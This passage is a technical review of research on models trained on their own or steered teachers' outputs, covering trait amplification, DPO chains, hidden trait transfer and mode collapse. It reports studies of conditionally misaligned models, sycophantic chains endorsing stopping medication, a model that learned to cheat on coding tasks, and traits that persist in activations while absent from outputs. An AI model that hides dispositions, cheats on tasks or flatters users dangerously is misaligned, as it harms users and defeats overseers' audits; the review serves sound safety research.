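The zeros in the right-hand column are only weak evidence that traits don't grow. For hopelessness, the first model's score rose from about 5 with 14 examples to about 40 with 16, and passed 80 with 18. Because the rise was so steep, a first model retrained with a different random seed often never acquired the trait. Those chains had no trait to amplify, so they don't show whether it would have grown if the first model had acquired it.

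### Documents, and chains that keep their weights

Roe and colleagues also ran chains on free-form documents, to imitate models that pretrain on web text written by earlier models. Each model continued neutral openings, such as one about a teenager winning a science competition, and the next model trained on the results. They tested bliss, misalignment and Nvidia pessimism in four Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The trait grew in 12 of 270 chains. In the clearest cases, with Qwen3-32B, it grew when each round used 30 documents but held or faded with 50. When the researchers reran one of these chains with other batch sizes and learning rates, the trait faded in most runs but grew again in several, so growth on documents may be a little less fragile than growth on chat responses.

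All of those document chains restarted each round. In another set, which carried the weights forward as in loop B, no chain amplified significantly. Carrying the weights forward also made little difference to hopelessness in the chat chains. It grew in 16 of 30 reruns with continuation and 20 of 30 with a restart. This fits the argument that training on a model's own samples doesn't consistently push it towards the trait.

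### Preference training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does provide such a push. For each pair of preferred and rejected responses to a prompt, the model minimises

−log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺) / p_ref(y⁺) ) − log( p(y⁻) / p_ref(y⁻) ) ] )

where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, p is the model in training, p_ref is a frozen reference model and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The expression in square brackets measures how much training has raised the preferred response relative to the rejected one. It starts at zero, because the two models start out identical, and the loss falls as it grows. The number β controls how far the model tends to move from the reference. When β is small, a large change in the probabilities produces only a modest fall in the loss, so training has reason to keep going.

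In the first round, the preferred responses were 100 examples of the trait, and the rejected ones were the original model's answers to the same prompts. Later rounds used 40 to 160 pairs each, and the latest model's response was always labelled as preferred over the original model's, regardless of quality. Roe and colleagues meant this to represent a developer who keeps updating a model for users who prefer its recent behaviour.

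When the weights carried over between rounds, traits grew reliably in Qwen3-4B-Instruct across a wide range of β values and dataset sizes. The lucky and bliss traits started near the original model's level and rose, in some runs to the top of the scale. Misanthropy rose moderately and misalignment hardly at all. Traits also grew when the rejected responses came from the model two rounds back instead of the original.

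With a restart, trait scores mostly stayed the same. They rose only when training combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset in each round, and they stopped rising after the second round.

### Why restarting prevents most of the growth

At the first step of a restarted round, DPO only imitates the previous model, by the earlier gradient argument. Later steps can go beyond imitation, and the loss function indicates roughly how far.

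Let P be the latest model's distribution over responses and Q the original model's. Suppose someone sees responses a and b, knowing that one came from each model. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a came from the latest model is

σ( log( P(a)/Q(a) ) − log( P(b)/Q(b) ) )

DPO fits a formula of the same shape, with β log(p/p_ref) in place of log(P/Q). With unlimited data and training, the two match when

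p(y) ∝ p_ref(y) · ( P(y)/Q(y) )^(1/β)

In a continued chain the reference is the latest model P, and in a restarted chain it is the original Q. Suppose the original model gives superstitious answers 10% of the time and the latest model 20%, so the odds have risen by a factor of 2.25, from 1/9 to 1/4. With β = 1, a continued student multiplies the latest model's odds by 2.25 again and reaches 36%, while a restarted student multiplies the original odds by 2.25 and reaches 20%, which makes it an exact copy of its predecessor.

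However, Roe and colleagues used β values from 0.025 to 0.4, and any value below 1 exaggerates the difference. At β = 0.4, the formula gives 65% for the continued student and 46% for the restarted one, so both would amplify the trait if fully trained.

The real chains stopped far short of that, because each model saw every pair only once and trained at a low learning rate. A restarted student can move only as far from the original model as one round of training takes it, whereas a continued student's movement accumulates over rounds. This would explain why the trait grew in restarted chains only with more data and a sustained learning rate, and why it then levelled off. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting the number of preference-training rounds that build on one another. If the calculation is a fair guide, the length of each round also matters, because a long enough round could amplify a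 trait even in a restarted student.

### The cost in coherence

Many of the chains that amplified a trait also damaged the text. By the last round, one chain for the "lucky" trait had roughly the highest possible trait score, but its responses were mostly repeated luck-related emojis. Llama chains that amplified hopelessness repeated "I'm sorry", while Qwen chains often echoed the prompt. Documents from a chain that amplified misalignment remained grammatical but shrank to short, repetitive insults. A developer who tracked only the trait score would have counted all of these chains as successes.

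The damage was milder under preference training. The judge's coherence scores stayed fairly high in most runs, although the average sentence in a representative bliss chain was much shorter by the fourth round. Roe and colleagues also measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in a response. It rose along with the trait in the lucky chains, so those models were not settling on a few stock answers. In three runs with large datasets and small β, the branching factor fell sharply and coherence collapsed.

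Roe and colleagues argue that the trade-off naturally protects against extreme amplification, since a model that has become incoherent is unlikely to be deployed. Their sycophancy chains weaken this argument. Those models relied on a repetitive template of praise but stayed superficially fluent, and they endorsed plans to stop taking medication or to replace surgery with essential oils. A trait that reads naturally at high strength can evidently grow a lot before the text becomes visibly incoherent.

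Automatic measures can also miss the damage. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, falls when the text repeats itself, so output can seem to improve as it becomes more repetitive. Roe and colleagues therefore also calculated perplexity on short slices of text, where the model can't use earlier repetitions to predict later ones.

### Political bias in GPT-2

Growth was much steadier in an earlier experiment. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 1,518 American news articles split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote a synthetic version of each article, using the title and successive 64-token blocks of the original as prompts and predicting the next 64 tokens each time. The next generation trained on the synthetic articles, and the process continued for ten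 generations. A classifier labelled the political leaning of each article.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-2's articles were 47% right-leaning and 48% centrist. Training on the balanced articles raised the right-leaning share to 54%, and it climbed to 68% by the sixth generation before stabilising. The centrist share stayed at about 35%, so almost no articles were left-leaning at the peak. Text quality fell throughout, and by the tenth generation most of the text was incoherent, even though perplexity kept improving.

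The growth probably came in part from GPT-2 generating its text deterministically, which normally means choosing the most likely token at every step. A model that slightly favours one framing then uses it every time, so the next model's training data contains no alternative. The training updates therefore don't cancel out as they do when a model trains on random samples of its own output.

The bias also differed from the traits that Roe and colleagues implanted, because GPT-2 already leaned away from left-wing articles before the chain began. Under the theory of iterated learning, a chain can exaggerate its learners' starting tendencies, so GPT-2's existing leaning would grow while an implanted love of omens would fade. The theory can't explain why bliss lasted for 20 rounds, but it suggests that a developer should expect more growth when steering towards something the model already tends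 to do.

Wang and colleagues also tried to stop the growth. Keeping 10% of the real articles in every generation's training data reduced the right-leaning share to 42% at the tenth generation and prevented the collapse in quality. Adding each new synthetic dataset to all the earlier ones had a similar effect. In a second experiment, they began with only centrist articles. Keeping 10% of those articles protected the quality of the text, but the centrist share still rose from 73% to 88%. The real articles had the same bias as the synthetic ones, so keeping some of them could not correct it.

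They argue from this that bias and text quality change through different mechanisms. They also looked for neurons whose weights changed along with each measure, and found 3,243 for bias and 1,033 for quality, with 389 in both groups. If the two groups were unrelated, chance would produce an overlap of about 364 among GPT-2's 9,216 neurons. The result therefore fits separate mechanisms, although it does not show that the groups overlap less than chance would predict. The experiment with centrist articles is more direct evidence, because bias grew while quality held steady.

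*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) also found that bias grew before a significant drop on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It measured how unequally models identified the professions of men and women from their biographies. This gap stayed at about 11 to 13 over repeated training on human-written text, but generally grew in chains trained on synthetic text, where it reached between 14 and 20. Like the sycophancy chains, this result suggests that lost coherence is not a reliable early warning.

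### What the chains imply for steered teachers

None of these chains began with a steered teacher, but that may matter less than it seems, because after the first round loop A runs exactly as the restarted chains do. If a baked trait behaves like a fine-tuned one, it should last for many rounds when the data is plentiful and shows the trait clearly, and fade or fluctuate when each round uses a few dozen examples.

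Steered and fine-tuned traits could still differ inside the model. Students of steered teachers shift along the steering vector, and Blank and colleagues found cosines above 0.3 even under full fine-tuning. Roe and colleagues measured behaviour, not activations, so it is unclear whether their fine-tuned traits lie along a single direction. Their trait examples were also extreme. A student of a gently steered teacher would start with a weaker trait, which would give the next student less evidence to learn from.

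The restarted and continued chains on ordinary text are weak evidence about re-steering, because nothing pushed their models toward the trait again after the first round. Continued preference training is a closer parallel to loop D because it kept pushing the model. However, DPO exaggerates whatever already separates the latest model from the original, so its push gets stronger as the two models diverge and can magnify accidental differences along with the trait. Re-steering adds the same vector each time, so it should produce steadier growth, at least while the vector keeps its effect, and it is not designed to reinforce other changes the student has picked up.

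### Prompting and baking again

The closest experiment to loop D is the repeated prompt baking of Bhargava and colleagues. If B is the baking procedure, u the prompt and θᵢ the weights after i rounds, then

θᵢ₊₁ = B(θᵢ, u)

They call the version with rounds of a single gradient step Prompt Pursuit. Its loss is

D_KL( p̄(· | u) ‖ p(·) )

where p is the model in training and p̄ is a copy of its current weights that stays fixed during the step. With a vector in place of the prompt, this would be loop D with very short rounds.

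Prompt Pursuit improved instruction following and strengthened personas. The personas stayed nearly constant through long conversations, whereas the influence of an ordinary prompt declined. Bhargava and colleagues observed that partially baking in a prompt to be sad produces moderately sad text, not a mixture of neutral and very sad answers. They think that going past the original prompt's strength extends the behaviour in the same way, and does more than make the most likely words even more likely.

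The paper gives no round-by-round curve to show whether the gains slow down or eventually reverse. Instruction following and persona strength are also poor measures of whether the text loses variety or coherence. Loop D might break down sooner than repeated prompting, because a strong vector can damage the text in a way a prompt usually doesn't.

In another experiment, they baked in a news item about the arrest of Telegram's founder, then a second about his release on bail. On 20 questions about both events, the model scored 55% with only the first item baked in and 77.5% with both, close to the 80% achieved with both items in the prompt. The second round therefore added to the first without erasing it. When two prompts contradicted each other, the order in which the researchers baked them in changed the result.

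### Repeated steering without baking

Some methods repeat the steering without the distillation. In *Self-Improving Model Steering* (2025), a model writes several responses to each prompt, and a reward model or the model itself ranks them. A learning algorithm uses the ranking to update functions that shift the activations towards the preferred responses. The model then writes the next set of responses with the updated steering. The paper argues that expected reward rises every round if the ranking is accurate enough. Only the steering functions carry over between rounds, and the original weights never change. The paper therefore shows that steering can improve over several rounds, but it doesn't test what happens once earlier rounds have been trained into the weights.

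Le, Hua and Chawla (2026) come closer in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, because they train a vector and the model's weights together. They start from a problem with hints in reinforcement learning. A model that sees the first half of a solution during training solves more problems, which makes the reward signal more useful, but it comes to depend on the hint. Without hints, the share of training problems that one such model solved at least once in eight attempts fell by 27 percentage points.

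In this method, the unsteered model answers each question both with and without a hint. A loss adapted from DPO adjusts the steering vector so that the steered model, given the question without the hint, favours the hinted answers over the unhinted ones. Reinforcement learning then updates the model's weights on both sets of answers. This cycle repeats at every training step. The vector is updated before the weights so that it fits the model that generated the answers.

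On competition mathematics and other benchmarks, this raised the average share of problems solved within eight attempts by 2.6% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 2.2% for Qwen3-4B-Base. Le and colleagues keep adjusting the vector as the model changes, which a re-steered loop might also need to do. But the steered model never generates the training data, and they never move the vector's effect into the weights, so the finished model still needs the vector when it runs.

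The methods that distil steering never steer a trained student. Lu and colleagues steer only the original model, and so do Du and colleagues, although they describe part of their work on shorter reasoning as self-evolution. Turning either method into loop D would mean steering the trained student and using it as the next teacher.

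## Can a trait stay inside a model that no longer shows it?

Roe and colleagues judged each trait by what their models wrote. But a trait could disappear from a model's text while training's effect on its activations remains. Vo and colleagues measured both text and activations over ten rounds. Their students named owls less and less often, and by the tenth round never named them when the system prompt was empty. Even then, the students' activations were still shifted in the direction of their owl-loving teachers.

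### Ten generations trained on numbers

The experiment follows loop A from the second round on, with each student learning subliminally from its predecessor's numbers. Vo and colleagues first fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 question-and-answer pairs in which every answer named the owl. Each of these teachers then continued 30,000 short number sequences. The researchers kept only responses made of digits, spaces and punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on all of them with rank-16 LoRA. That student produced the numbers used to train the next student, and so on to the tenth generation.

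They ran three such chains and two controls. One control started from a model with no owl training. In the other, the teacher preferred owls but answered mostly in words when asked for numbers, so only 444 of its responses passed the filter.

Both measurements used the same 20 prompts, each asking the model to choose an animal. The first was a keyword screen that counted responses containing "owl", "owls" or "owlet". A human annotator audited 340 responses and agreed with the screen on all of them. The original model named no owls in 300 responses.

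The second measurement is an activation probe. For each teacher, the researchers averaged its shift from the original model over a separate set of prompts:

d = mean of [ h(teacher) − h(original) ]

Here h is the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. To score a model M in the first chain, they combined the shifts d₂ and d₃ of the other two chains' teachers into a direction of length one and measured how far M had moved along it:

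u = (d₂ + d₃) / ‖d₂ + d₃‖

score = u · [ h(M) − h(original) ]

The score measures how far the student has shifted in the teachers' direction, so it falls if the shift shrinks or turns away from that direction. Leaving out a chain's own teacher keeps that teacher's quirks from inflating its students' scores.

### A loss that slows down

With Qwen's default system prompt, the teachers named owls in every response, the first-round students in 55.6% of responses, and the tenth-round students in 21.1%. The displacement at layer 24 of 28 fell less, to about 0.75 of the teacher's value after one round and 0.58 after ten.

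The first round caused the largest loss on both measures. But it also differed from the later rounds because its teachers had learned from text about owls, whereas every student learned from numbers. The nine later rounds are therefore the fairer test of whether a repeated procedure loses a constant fraction each time.

The displacement faded more slowly in later generations. Each student kept an average of 95.5% of its predecessor's displacement between generations one and five, and 98.5% between generations five and ten. The share of owl responses followed the same pattern, with average retention rising from 86% to 93% per round.

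Vo and colleagues found that a power law describes the displacement closely:

displacement at generation k ∝ k^(−0.11)

Under this law, the fraction kept from one generation to the next is (k/(k + 1))^0.11, which rises from 0.93 at the first step towards 1. Each doubling of the chain's length reduces the displacement by about 7%. A curve fitted to only the first seven generations predicted 0.589, 0.582 and 0.575 for the next three, and the measured values were 0.587, 0.583 and 0.575.

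The good fit does not settle what happens later. A curve that levels off at 0.56 also comes within about 0.003 of the displacements reported for generations one, five, eight, nine and ten:

0.56 + 0.186 × 0.756^(k−1)

The table compares the two curves with a constant 4.5% loss per round. All values are shares of the teacher's displacement.

| Generation | Measured | Constant loss | Power law | Floor at 0.56 |
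|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 30 | – | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 100 | – | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

Ten generations of data are enough to reject the constant loss but not to choose between the other two, which differ by only 0.05 at generation 30. The behavioural data don't settle the question either. A curve with a floor of 23% fit slightly better than one that falls to zero, but the measured rate at generation ten is already below that floor.

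The decline may slow because a teacher's displacement has several parts, some of which training on numbers copies better than others. The poorly copied parts would vanish within a few rounds, leaving mostly the part that copies well. For example, if 0.61 of the teacher's displacement lost 0.8% per round after the first round and another 0.14 lost 30%, the totals at generations one, five and ten would be 0.75, 0.62 and 0.57, close to the measured values. The constant-fraction model would then hold for each part, though not for the total. No one has tested this explanation, but it would mean that a long loop A preserves only a portion of what the first teacher had.

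### Removing the system prompt

Every student in the chains was trained with Qwen's default system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant. Vo and colleagues also tested the students with an empty system prompt and with one that identified them as ChatGPT. The tenth-generation students named owls in 38 of 180 responses with the default prompt, 3 with the ChatGPT prompt and none with the empty prompt. The displacement still stayed positive on every test prompt in all three chains.

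The screen could still detect owls under the empty prompt, since the teachers named them in 80% of their responses there. But the audit covered only 15 of the tenth generation's responses under that prompt, so it can't rule out a modest number of missed expressions.

A positive displacement can still be small. Emptying the system prompt cut the tenth-generation students' displacement to 30% of its value under the default prompt. The next table gives each displacement as a share of the teacher's displacement under the default prompt.

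| Student | System prompt | Displacement | Responses naming owls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | Default | 0.75 | 55.6% |
| Generation 10 | Default | 0.58 | 21.1% |
| Generation 10 | ChatGPT | 0.38 | 1.7% |
| Generation 1 | Empty | 0.25 | 1.1% |
| Generation 10 | Empty | 0.17 | 0% |

Students with smaller displacements name owls less often, whether the displacement is smaller because of more distillation rounds or a different prompt. We may therefore not need a special mechanism to explain why a student with the empty prompt no longer shows the trait. Its remaining displacement may be too small to change which animal it names.

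The teachers complicate this account because they show that displacement along this one direction doesn't determine behaviour by itself. The published ratios imply that the teachers had about 0.63 of their default displacement under the empty prompt. That puts them between the first and tenth generations in the table, yet they named owls far more often than either.

### Steering the original model with the student's shift

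Vo and colleagues then tested whether the student's shift could produce the trait. They took the average difference between each tenth-generation student and the original model, measured under the default prompt, and used it as a steering vector at layer 26 of the original model. At a strength of 93% of the typical activation's length, the steered model named owls in 21.1% of responses with the default prompt and 18.9% with the empty one. At half that strength, the rates were 2.8% and 6.1%. Vectors computed the same way from the two control chains never led the model to name owls at either strength.

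The vector therefore still works when the prompt is empty. But the researchers measured it with the default prompt in place, so the experiment doesn't show that the student still has the whole vector when the prompt is empty. Together, the vector's continued effect and the drop in displacement suggest that the system prompt mainly controls how much of the shift the student produces.

Steering also depends much more on the layer than reading with a probe does. The probe was positive at all 28 layers, but steering the original model with the teachers' direction produced owls in at most 2% of responses at layers 1 to 20, compared with 98% at layer 26. A probe can thus easily detect a displacement in an early layer where added steering rarely changes the answer.

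### Why the trait might depend on the prompt

The simplest explanation, which Vo and colleagues also favour, is that training tied the trait to the training context. Every training example contained the same system prompt, so a LoRA can reduce its prediction error by producing the shift when that prompt is present, and producing it elsewhere does not reduce the error further. A rank-1 LoRA, for instance, acts like a steering vector of varying strength. If that strength depends mainly on features of the system prompt, it falls when the prompt is missing.

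Single-round experiments support this explanation. Nief and colleagues used the ChatGPT system prompt when training a rank-8 student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers with that prompt and in 0.9% with Qwen's default. Transfer also occurred when the system prompt was empty in both training and testing, but then it depended on the markers that separate chat turns, the only text the two contexts shared. Transfer apparently depends on the match between the training and testing contexts rather than on any particular prompt.

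They also copied activations from a student running with the Qwen prompt into the original model running with the ChatGPT prompt. This recreated the preference when they inserted the activations at many positions, but not when they inserted them at the last token before the response. Like the steering experiment, this result indicates that a shift produced in one context can work in another.

The effects in the two studies probably have different internal mechanisms. Nief and colleagues traced the effect to the early feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, while Vo and colleagues trained only attention weights. The ten-generation chains also did not vary the training prompt. Varying it would be the most direct test of the explanation.

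A model can also learn a trait from examples that openly show it, yet display that trait only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to less than 0.4% of general questions. The rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the code in the training data. In models trained only on insecure code, later training on as many as 10,000 ordinary conversations eliminated the harmful or hostile answers on standard tests, but the models still gave them when prompts contained code-related cues.

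Ordinary baking therefore also risks making the trait depend on context. A developer may mix the steered teacher's text with ordinary conversations to protect the student's general abilities. If the steered examples have a recognisable format or subject, the student could learn to show the trait only in similar contexts.

### How far the owl experiment generalises

The ten-generation result comes from three chains, two of which are not typical. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers with the same procedure and different random seeds. All eight named owls in every response, but the share of their number responses that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The researchers chose two of the three main chains because a large share of their teachers' number responses passed, which gave the first students more training data.

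The amount of training data matters a great deal. When the researchers cut one successful teacher's data to 444 examples, its student named owls in 3.9% of responses, compared with 36.7% for a student trained on the full set and 2.5% for the original model. All three figures come from an older set of prompts than the main results. The slow decay therefore applies to chains in which the trait had already reached the first student, and is little evidence of how often that happens.

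The experiment also used only one harmless trait, one base model and one main LoRA setting. Steering with the student's shift was enough to produce some owl answers, but the researchers didn't remove the shift from the students to see whether the preference would disappear. Blank and colleagues ran that test after a single round and eliminated more than half of the preference, so the shift is probably also an important cause in the longer chains.

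A more basic limitation is that the probe requires activations from teachers already known to have the trait, so it can confirm a suspected owl preference but cannot discover an unknown one. Vo and colleagues tried to build substitute probes from the original model alone. By generation ten, a direction computed from owl questions and neutral questions no longer gave a clearly positive reading in two of the three chains. A direction computed from owl and dolphin questions stayed positive, but a decoy computed from two sets of dolphin questions also gave positive readings of about the same size.

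A displacement of 25 to 31 units along the teachers' direction does not prove that a student prefers owls. Students in the failed chain, whose teacher supplied only 444 examples, had displacements in that range under the default prompt, but their own shift produced no owls when used for steering. The tenth-generation students in the successful chains had almost the same displacements, 26 to 31 units, under the empty prompt. Comparing the chains under the same prompt is more informative, because the failed chain's tenth-generation student had a displacement of almost exactly zero under the empty prompt.

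Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways largely unrelated to the intended trait. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, induced 24 traits in language models by prompting and training, and found the same drift in behaviour whichever trait they targeted. A probe could detect such a drift if it also affects activations, so a useful control needs to go through the same training without the trait.

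### Checking a baked model

Unlike someone auditing an unfamiliar model, a developer who bakes in a steering vector already has the original model and the vector, so they can measure the student's displacement along the vector without building a probe from other teachers. Repeating the measurement with the training prompt, an empty prompt and several unrelated prompts would show how much the displacement depends on context. Measuring a control student trained on the unsteered model's text would show how much of it comes from fine-tuning in general.

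An auditor who doesn't know the trait can still learn a lot by comparing the student with the original model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) averaged the difference between the two models' activations over the first few tokens of unrelated web text. They converted this difference into words and also used it to steer the fine-tuned model. An AI agent that saw the results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. One was a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences. An agent that could only chat with the models succeeded for 39%, even with ten times as many exchanges. However, in models trained on false facts, adding an equal amount of unrelated text to the training data removed most of the trace that the method relies on.

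Researchers can also look for signs of a disposition without computing such a difference. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) built a tool that lists the words an activation tends to make a model produce later. They applied it to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then undergone safety training. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" ranked highly as the model began responding to ordinary coding requests that gave it no opportunity to cheat. These words almost never ranked highly in a baseline model. The researchers warn that a sufficiently practised behaviour might leave no such sign.

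Output tests are still necessary alongside these tools, since a displacement matters only if it can affect behaviour in some context. But the absence of a trait under one prompt is poor evidence that a model is safe to use as the next teacher. Under the empty prompt, the first-generation students in the owl chains named owls in 2 of 180 responses. Under the default prompt, they named owls in more than half, and the next generation learned the preference from the numbers they wrote under that prompt.

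## Why does training on its own outputs make a model less varied?

A chain of models can keep its trait and still lose much of the range of answers the original model could give. Some of this loss is intended: if a model gives brief answers 40% of the time and steering raises the share to 90%, its outputs become more uniform because the steering worked. The harm is in losing variety unrelated to the trait, such as different ways of solving a problem. Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on a few of the responses it could once give. Repeated training can cause this through small samples, sampling that favours likely text, and selection of which outputs to keep.

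A simple measure of variety is the chance that two independently sampled responses are of different kinds:

D = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the probability of kind i. A model that splits 60/40 between two kinds of answer has D = 0.48, and one that splits 98/2 has D = 0.04.

### Too few samples

Suppose 1% of a model's answers take some unusual form. The probability that a sample of 100 answers contains none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, compared with about 0.004% for a sample of 1,000. If the sample contains none, a student that reproduced its frequencies exactly would never give such an answer, and neither would any later student in the chain.

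The average loss of variety has an exact formula. In a sample of n responses, the share p̂ᵢ of kind i has mean pᵢ and variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n, so the average of p̂ᵢ² is pᵢ² + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n. Summing over all kinds and subtracting from 1 gives

E[D_new] = D − D/n = (1 − 1/n)D

After ten rounds of 100 samples each, 90% of the original variety remains on average. With 30 samples per round, as in some of Roe and colleagues' chains, 71% remains. With 10,000 samples per round, 99.9% remains.

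Large datasets protect variety less than these figures suggest, because n counts only the examples in which a particular choice comes up. If 20 of 10,000 prompts ask for a condolence letter, then n is 20 for the choice between two ways of opening one, and 60% of that variety remains after ten rounds. The formula probably overstates the loss, though, because a language model also learns from similar prompts and rarely gives any response a probability of exactly zero.

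Averages over many chains also hide what happens in a single one. The unusual answer's expected share stays at 1% because sampling errors cancel out on average. But in a long enough chain, the answer has a 99% chance of disappearing and a 1% chance of becoming the only answer. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues for defining collapse by the outcome of a single chain, since developers run only one.

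### What counts as model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023 and made it widely known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. In one example, they repeatedly fit a bell curve to samples from the previous curve. The curve's spread shrinks towards zero while its centre moves away from where it started. They also fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and then on its own outputs.

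Researchers have since used "collapse" to mean different things. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some refer to rising error on real data, others to the loss of variance, rare examples or whole groups of outputs, and another to the appearance of text the original model would never have produced. In the OPT-125M experiment, error on real text, measured by perplexity, rose, then fell back and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Shumailov and colleagues called this collapse because later models generated text the original would never have produced. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that it isn't collapse under several of the other definitions.

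They also argue that the most alarming results assume an unrealistic procedure, in which developers discard all earlier data and train each model only on its predecessor's outputs. That objection is fair for forecasts about models pretrained on the web, but a developer who uses only the latest teacher's text in loops A to D is following exactly that procedure.

### Sampling that favours likely text

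Developers often generate text at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens likelier and reduces errors. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. For a choice between two options, this raises the odds to the power 1/T. If every student imitates the sampled text perfectly, the odds after k rounds are

(p/(1 − p))^(1/Tᵏ)

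A 60/40 choice has odds of 1.5. One round of training on outputs sampled at temperature 0.8 raises the odds to 1.5^1.25, or about 1.66, which is a split of 62/38. After ten rounds the exponent is 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.3, and the split is 98/2.

| Temperature | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60/40 | 60/40 | 60/40 |
| 0.9 | 61/39 | 67/33 | 76/24 |
| 0.8 | 62/38 | 78/22 | 98/2 |

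More data can't prevent this loss of variety, because a larger sample only helps the model learn the sharpened distribution more accurately. The loss in a single round is also small enough to miss in testing.

Other features of the sampling program can have the same effect, even at temperature 1. Masked diffusion language models start from a blank answer and fill in several positions at each step. The program samples those positions independently, so words chosen together may not match. If the answer could be either "San Francisco" or "Los Angeles", the program might produce "San Angeles". Even a student that learned perfectly from this text would differ from the model that wrote it.

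Han (2026), in *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models*, ran four rounds of self-distillation with two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. In each round, the latest model answered 2,000 grade-school mathematics questions at temperature 1, and LoRA training then continued on those answers, as in loop B. The usual decoding rule samples a token for every blank position but keeps only the tokens the model gave the highest probability. Han proves for a simplified case that this rule never makes a position's distribution less concentrated. The table shows how similar the answers became, measured by Self-BLEU, which rises as answers share more wording.

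| Chain | Self-BLEU, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, all answers | 0.62, 0.73 | 61%, 50% |
| Dream, all answers | 0.43, 0.62 | 42%, 30% |
| LLaDA, correct answers only | 0.62, 0.80 | 61%, 65% |

A second LLaDA chain trained on all answers ended with similar Self-BLEU but only 40% accuracy, so the size of the accuracy loss is uncertain. Training only on correct answers prevented the loss, but the answers became even more alike.

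Han also tried filling positions in random order, which caused a different failure. LLaDA's first end-of-answer marker moved from position 199 to position 47 on average, but text continued after it. According to measurements of the first round, about half of that round's shift came from the sampling program and half from errors in training. Ordinary language models write one token at a time, so at temperature 1 their samples follow their own distribution, and only the training errors remain.

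### Filters and judges

A filter can narrow a model's outputs even if every response it keeps is good. Suppose a model solves a type of problem by algebra half the time and by drawing a diagram the other half. If 90% of the algebraic answers and 60% of the diagram answers are correct, a correctness filter multiplies the odds of algebra by 1.5. Ten rounds of filtering and training multiply them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so 98% of the answers use algebra.

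A judge that picks the best of several responses has a similar effect. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, analyse a loop in which a judge chooses among K candidates with probabilities proportional to e^r, where r is a response's reward. If K is large and the next model learns the chosen responses perfectly, then

p_new(x) = p(x) · e^r(x) / E[e^r]

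where E is the average over the current model's responses. Anything with an above-average value of e^r gains probability, and the average then rises, so a response needs an ever higher reward to keep its share. Earlier work by Ferbach and colleagues, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), analysed the same loop with one fixed reward, where the model ends up producing only the highest-scoring outputs.

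Falahati and colleagues proved that two judges with different preferences can prevent this. In each selection, the first judge decides with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. For a simple case, let there be two kinds of response, and let each judge multiply the odds of its favourite by c. Their update rule then gives a stable share for the first judge's favourite:

(q(c + 1) − 1) / (c − 1)

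With c = 1.5 and equal use of the judges, the model settles at 50/50. If the first judge makes 55% of the selections, its favourite settles at 75%, and at 60% or more its favourite reaches 100%. As c grows, the favourite's share approaches q, so stronger preferences make the mixture more stable. Mixing judges therefore preserves variety only if neither judge dominates or if both have strong preferences. Responses that neither judge favours still disappear.

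### When the teacher changes with the student

In on-policy distillation, the teacher's feedback can favour typical responses even though nobody selects whole responses. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies a teacher that is a slowly updated copy of the student, with one of the student's correct answers in its prompt. Common solutions appear in the prompt more often, so the teacher gives higher probability to responses that resemble them. Rare but correct solutions get less support and become rarer.

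They compared this method with GRPO, which gives every correct answer the same reward, on four sets of science questions. The table gives the average percentage of questions solved in one attempt (pass@1) and at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16).

| Model and method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
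| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 |

Self-distillation gave better single answers than the other training method, but further attempts added less. This comparison doesn't show how much variety either method removed from the original model. Self-distillation again produced the least variety in a graph path-finding task, where the researchers could count the kinds of route a model tried. Giving the teacher more diverse demonstrations from other models did not help.

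A steering vector may narrow the student less in this respect, because it doesn't point the teacher to one particular solution. Lu and colleagues' steered teacher raised pass@12 on coding problems more than pass@1, which at least shows that training with a steered teacher need not reduce the number of problems a model can solve.

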